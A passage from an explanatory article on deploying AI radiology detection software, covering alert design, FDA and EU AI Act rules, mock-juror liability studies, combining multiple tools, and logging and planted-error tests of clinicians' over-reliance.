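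A persuasive rationale could do the most harm on the nodule film, because she can find little on the film to check it against. The card lists common causes of false alarms, such as a nipple shadow or a blood vessel seen end-on, and shows any earlier film. She doesn't have to settle the question that night, so she sends the film to the radiologist as non-urgent.

The pneumothorax justifies an interruption because the patient may be about to go home. The pop-up appears as soon as the physician records "normal", and the card describes what to look for, a thin line with no lung markings beyond it. If she sees the line, she acts on it. If she decides it is a skin fold, she picks that as her reason for dismissing the alert, and the film goes to the top of the radiologist's list. If the software had also missed the pneumothorax, she would have seen a tick, the patient would have gone home, and no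 radiologist would have read the film until morning.

### What the law allows on the screen

In the United States, what the software can display depends partly on its FDA classification. Triage software may not mark the location of a finding. Under the regulations in eCFR, an image analyser can mark part of an image, but it is not for triage or for recommending a diagnosis. Detection and diagnosis software can report a finding's presence, location and characteristics, so it is the best fit for a box labelled "possible pneumothorax".

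Makers of detection and diagnosis software also have to test it with the kind of clinicians who will use it and describe the intended reading procedure in the labelling. If a hospital gives emergency physicians a product made for radiologists, or shows results before clinicians read the X-ray when the maker tested showing them afterwards, it has no evidence from those tests for the way it uses the product.

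The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), final guidance from January, explains which decision support software is not regulated as a medical device. The software must meet four criteria, one of which rules out analysing medical images, so software that reads chest X-rays is still a device. A program that only summarises a radiologist's findings may fall outside device regulation.

Another FDA criterion is still useful for designing a display. Physicians must be able to review the basis of a recommendation independently, so that they don't rely mainly on the software. The FDA recommends telling them in plain language how developers built and tested the software, on what data, and what is unknown or missing for the patient. It advises putting the most decision-relevant information first and making further detail available, to avoid "information overload". Showing a box and one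 line of text, with the rest available on a click, comes close to this.

The agency also holds that software for urgent decisions can't meet this criterion, because the physician is unlikely to have time to review the basis for its recommendation. A suspected pneumothorax in an emergency department requires such a decision. A longer explanation would not solve that problem, and testing the software thoroughly beforehand matters more.

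Article 13 of the European Union's AI Act requires makers of high-risk systems to design them so that users can interpret the output, and to supply instructions that cover accuracy and known risks. Article 14 requires a design that lets people oversee the system, which includes understanding its limits, staying alert to over-reliance and being able to disregard its output. Neither article requires a written rationale for every X-ray. A hard stop that made a finding difficult to reject would fit poorly with Article 14.

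According to the law firm Taylor Wessing, the EU has moved the date these duties apply to AI in medical devices from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028. Freshfields, another law firm, points out that the obligations have not changed, so a hospital that signs a multi-year contract now should ask whether the product will meet them.

### Liability for rejecting the software

A radiologist who rejects a correct AI flag may be in a worse legal position than one who had no AI software. Researchers at Brown University led an experiment in which more than 1,300 people judged hypothetical lawsuits against radiologists who had missed an abnormality. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) gives these results for a missed brain bleed.

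| What the mock jurors read | Sided with the patient |
|---|---|
| No AI | 56% |
| AI also missed the bleed | 50% |
| AI also missed it, and jurors learned how often its negative results are wrong | About 33% |
| AI found the bleed | Nearly 75% |

Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* reports that the same group then tested reading order with 282 people, using the same kind of case, in which the software flagged the scan but the radiologist saw no bleed. Nearly 75% of the mock jurors faulted a radiologist who had read the scan only after seeing the flag, compared with 53% for one who had read it both before and after. If the groups were equal in size, the true difference is probably between 11 and 33 percentage points.

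Reading twice brought the verdicts back to about where they were without AI, although this compares results from two experiments. The finding gives hospitals a legal reason to record the first reading and its time, though each film then needs a second look. The participants answered questions individually about a short scenario, rather than as a jury that had heard both sides, and nobody asked them about a flag that turned out to be false.

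Grayson Baird, one of the researchers, argues that radiologists may stop contradicting the software because "the cost of disagreeing with it is too high". Patients would then get unnecessary scans. In the 1,000-film example, a radiologist who accepted every pneumothorax flag to avoid lawsuits would act on 49 false ones. Displaying how often such flags are right might help her in court as well as in reading the film, since mock jurors were more lenient when they knew the software's error rates. Writing down her reason for rejecting a flag might also help, but neither experiment tested this.

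### Several tools, one reader

A hospital that settles these questions for one AI product may face them again when it buys others. *Taming AI Sprawl in Radiology* (Imaging Technology News, 2026) describes a radiologist opening a chest CT on which one tool writes its findings into the image archive, another posts a risk score in its own list and a third needs a separate login. Each defines "urgent" differently. The article relies on the founder of a company that sells a platform for combining such tools, but the complaint fits research on alerts, which found that each additional reminder per visit was associated with a lower acceptance rate.

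More tools find more disease. *Retrospective comparison of three commercial artificial intelligence algorithms* ran three products on 3,902 head CTs that two radiologists had also read. The scans contained 176 bleeds, including eight that both radiologists missed and at least one tool caught. But 209 scans without a bleed needed further review because a radiologist or a tool had called them positive. That is about 26 for each of those eight bleeds.

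The number of false alarms depends heavily on how the hospital combines the results. Suppose three tools each have 90% sensitivity and 95% specificity for pneumothorax and make errors independently.

| Rule for showing a flag | Pneumothoraces flagged | Normal films flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Any one tool | 99.9% | 14.3% |
| At least two of the three | 97.2% | 0.7% |

Real tools make similar mistakes on the same odd shadows, so their agreement is weaker evidence than the table implies. The radiologist should still see one combined result, in one place, with one scale of urgency. If the tools disagree, the result can read "two of three tools".

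Somebody has to build and maintain the combined display, and it becomes a single point of failure. The law may be a smaller obstacle in the United States. FDA guidance treats a summary of approved detection software's findings as medical information, not image analysis, so a display that only lists existing results could be exempt from regulation if it met the other criteria. A display that issued urgent warnings would still be regulated.

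### What to log after installation

Before the software goes live, the hospital should decide what to record and what it will change in response.

| Record | What it can reveal | Possible response |
|---|---|---|
| Physician's answer before and after the result | How often the software changes a mind, and whether for the better | Move the cut-off for flags |
| Share of cards and rationales that physicians open | Whether anyone wants the detail | Remove what nobody opens |
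| Dwell time on opened text | How much of it they could have read | Shorten it and put the key words first |
| Responses to planted errors | How often they accept wrong advice | Retrain staff or withdraw the rationale |

A low open rate is harmless if physicians skip the rationale only on films where they already agree with the AI, so the hospital should count openings separately for films where they disagree. It should also compare dwell time with the length of the text, because a physician who closes a 160-word rationale after 5 seconds can have read only about 20 words. Both measures will probably fall after the first weeks, so early figures are likely to overstate how much physicians use the rationale. The hospital should also count rejections of true and false flags separately, as the measure that Ray and colleagues propose would require.

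Planted errors are the only item in the table that directly tests over-reliance. The hospital takes an archived film with a known diagnosis, attaches a wrong AI result and puts it on the reading list. As soon as the physician answers, a message must tell them that the film is a test, so that nobody acts on it. Some test films should carry correct results, because physicians would otherwise learn to reject the software whenever they suspect a test. Others should carry no result, to show how often physicians get the same kind of film wrong without the software.

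A reader shown one wrong result a week would see 52 in a year. If she accepted 30% of them, the margin of error would be about 12 points either way. That is too wide to rank colleagues, but it would still reveal a reader who accepts nearly everything. Ten readers together would see 520, with a margin of about 4 points.

Staff should know beforehand that the tests exist and who can see individual results, particularly since a record of rejected flags could be used in a lawsuit. The hospital also has to measure its baseline again after each update from the maker, because a new version can change how often flags are right.
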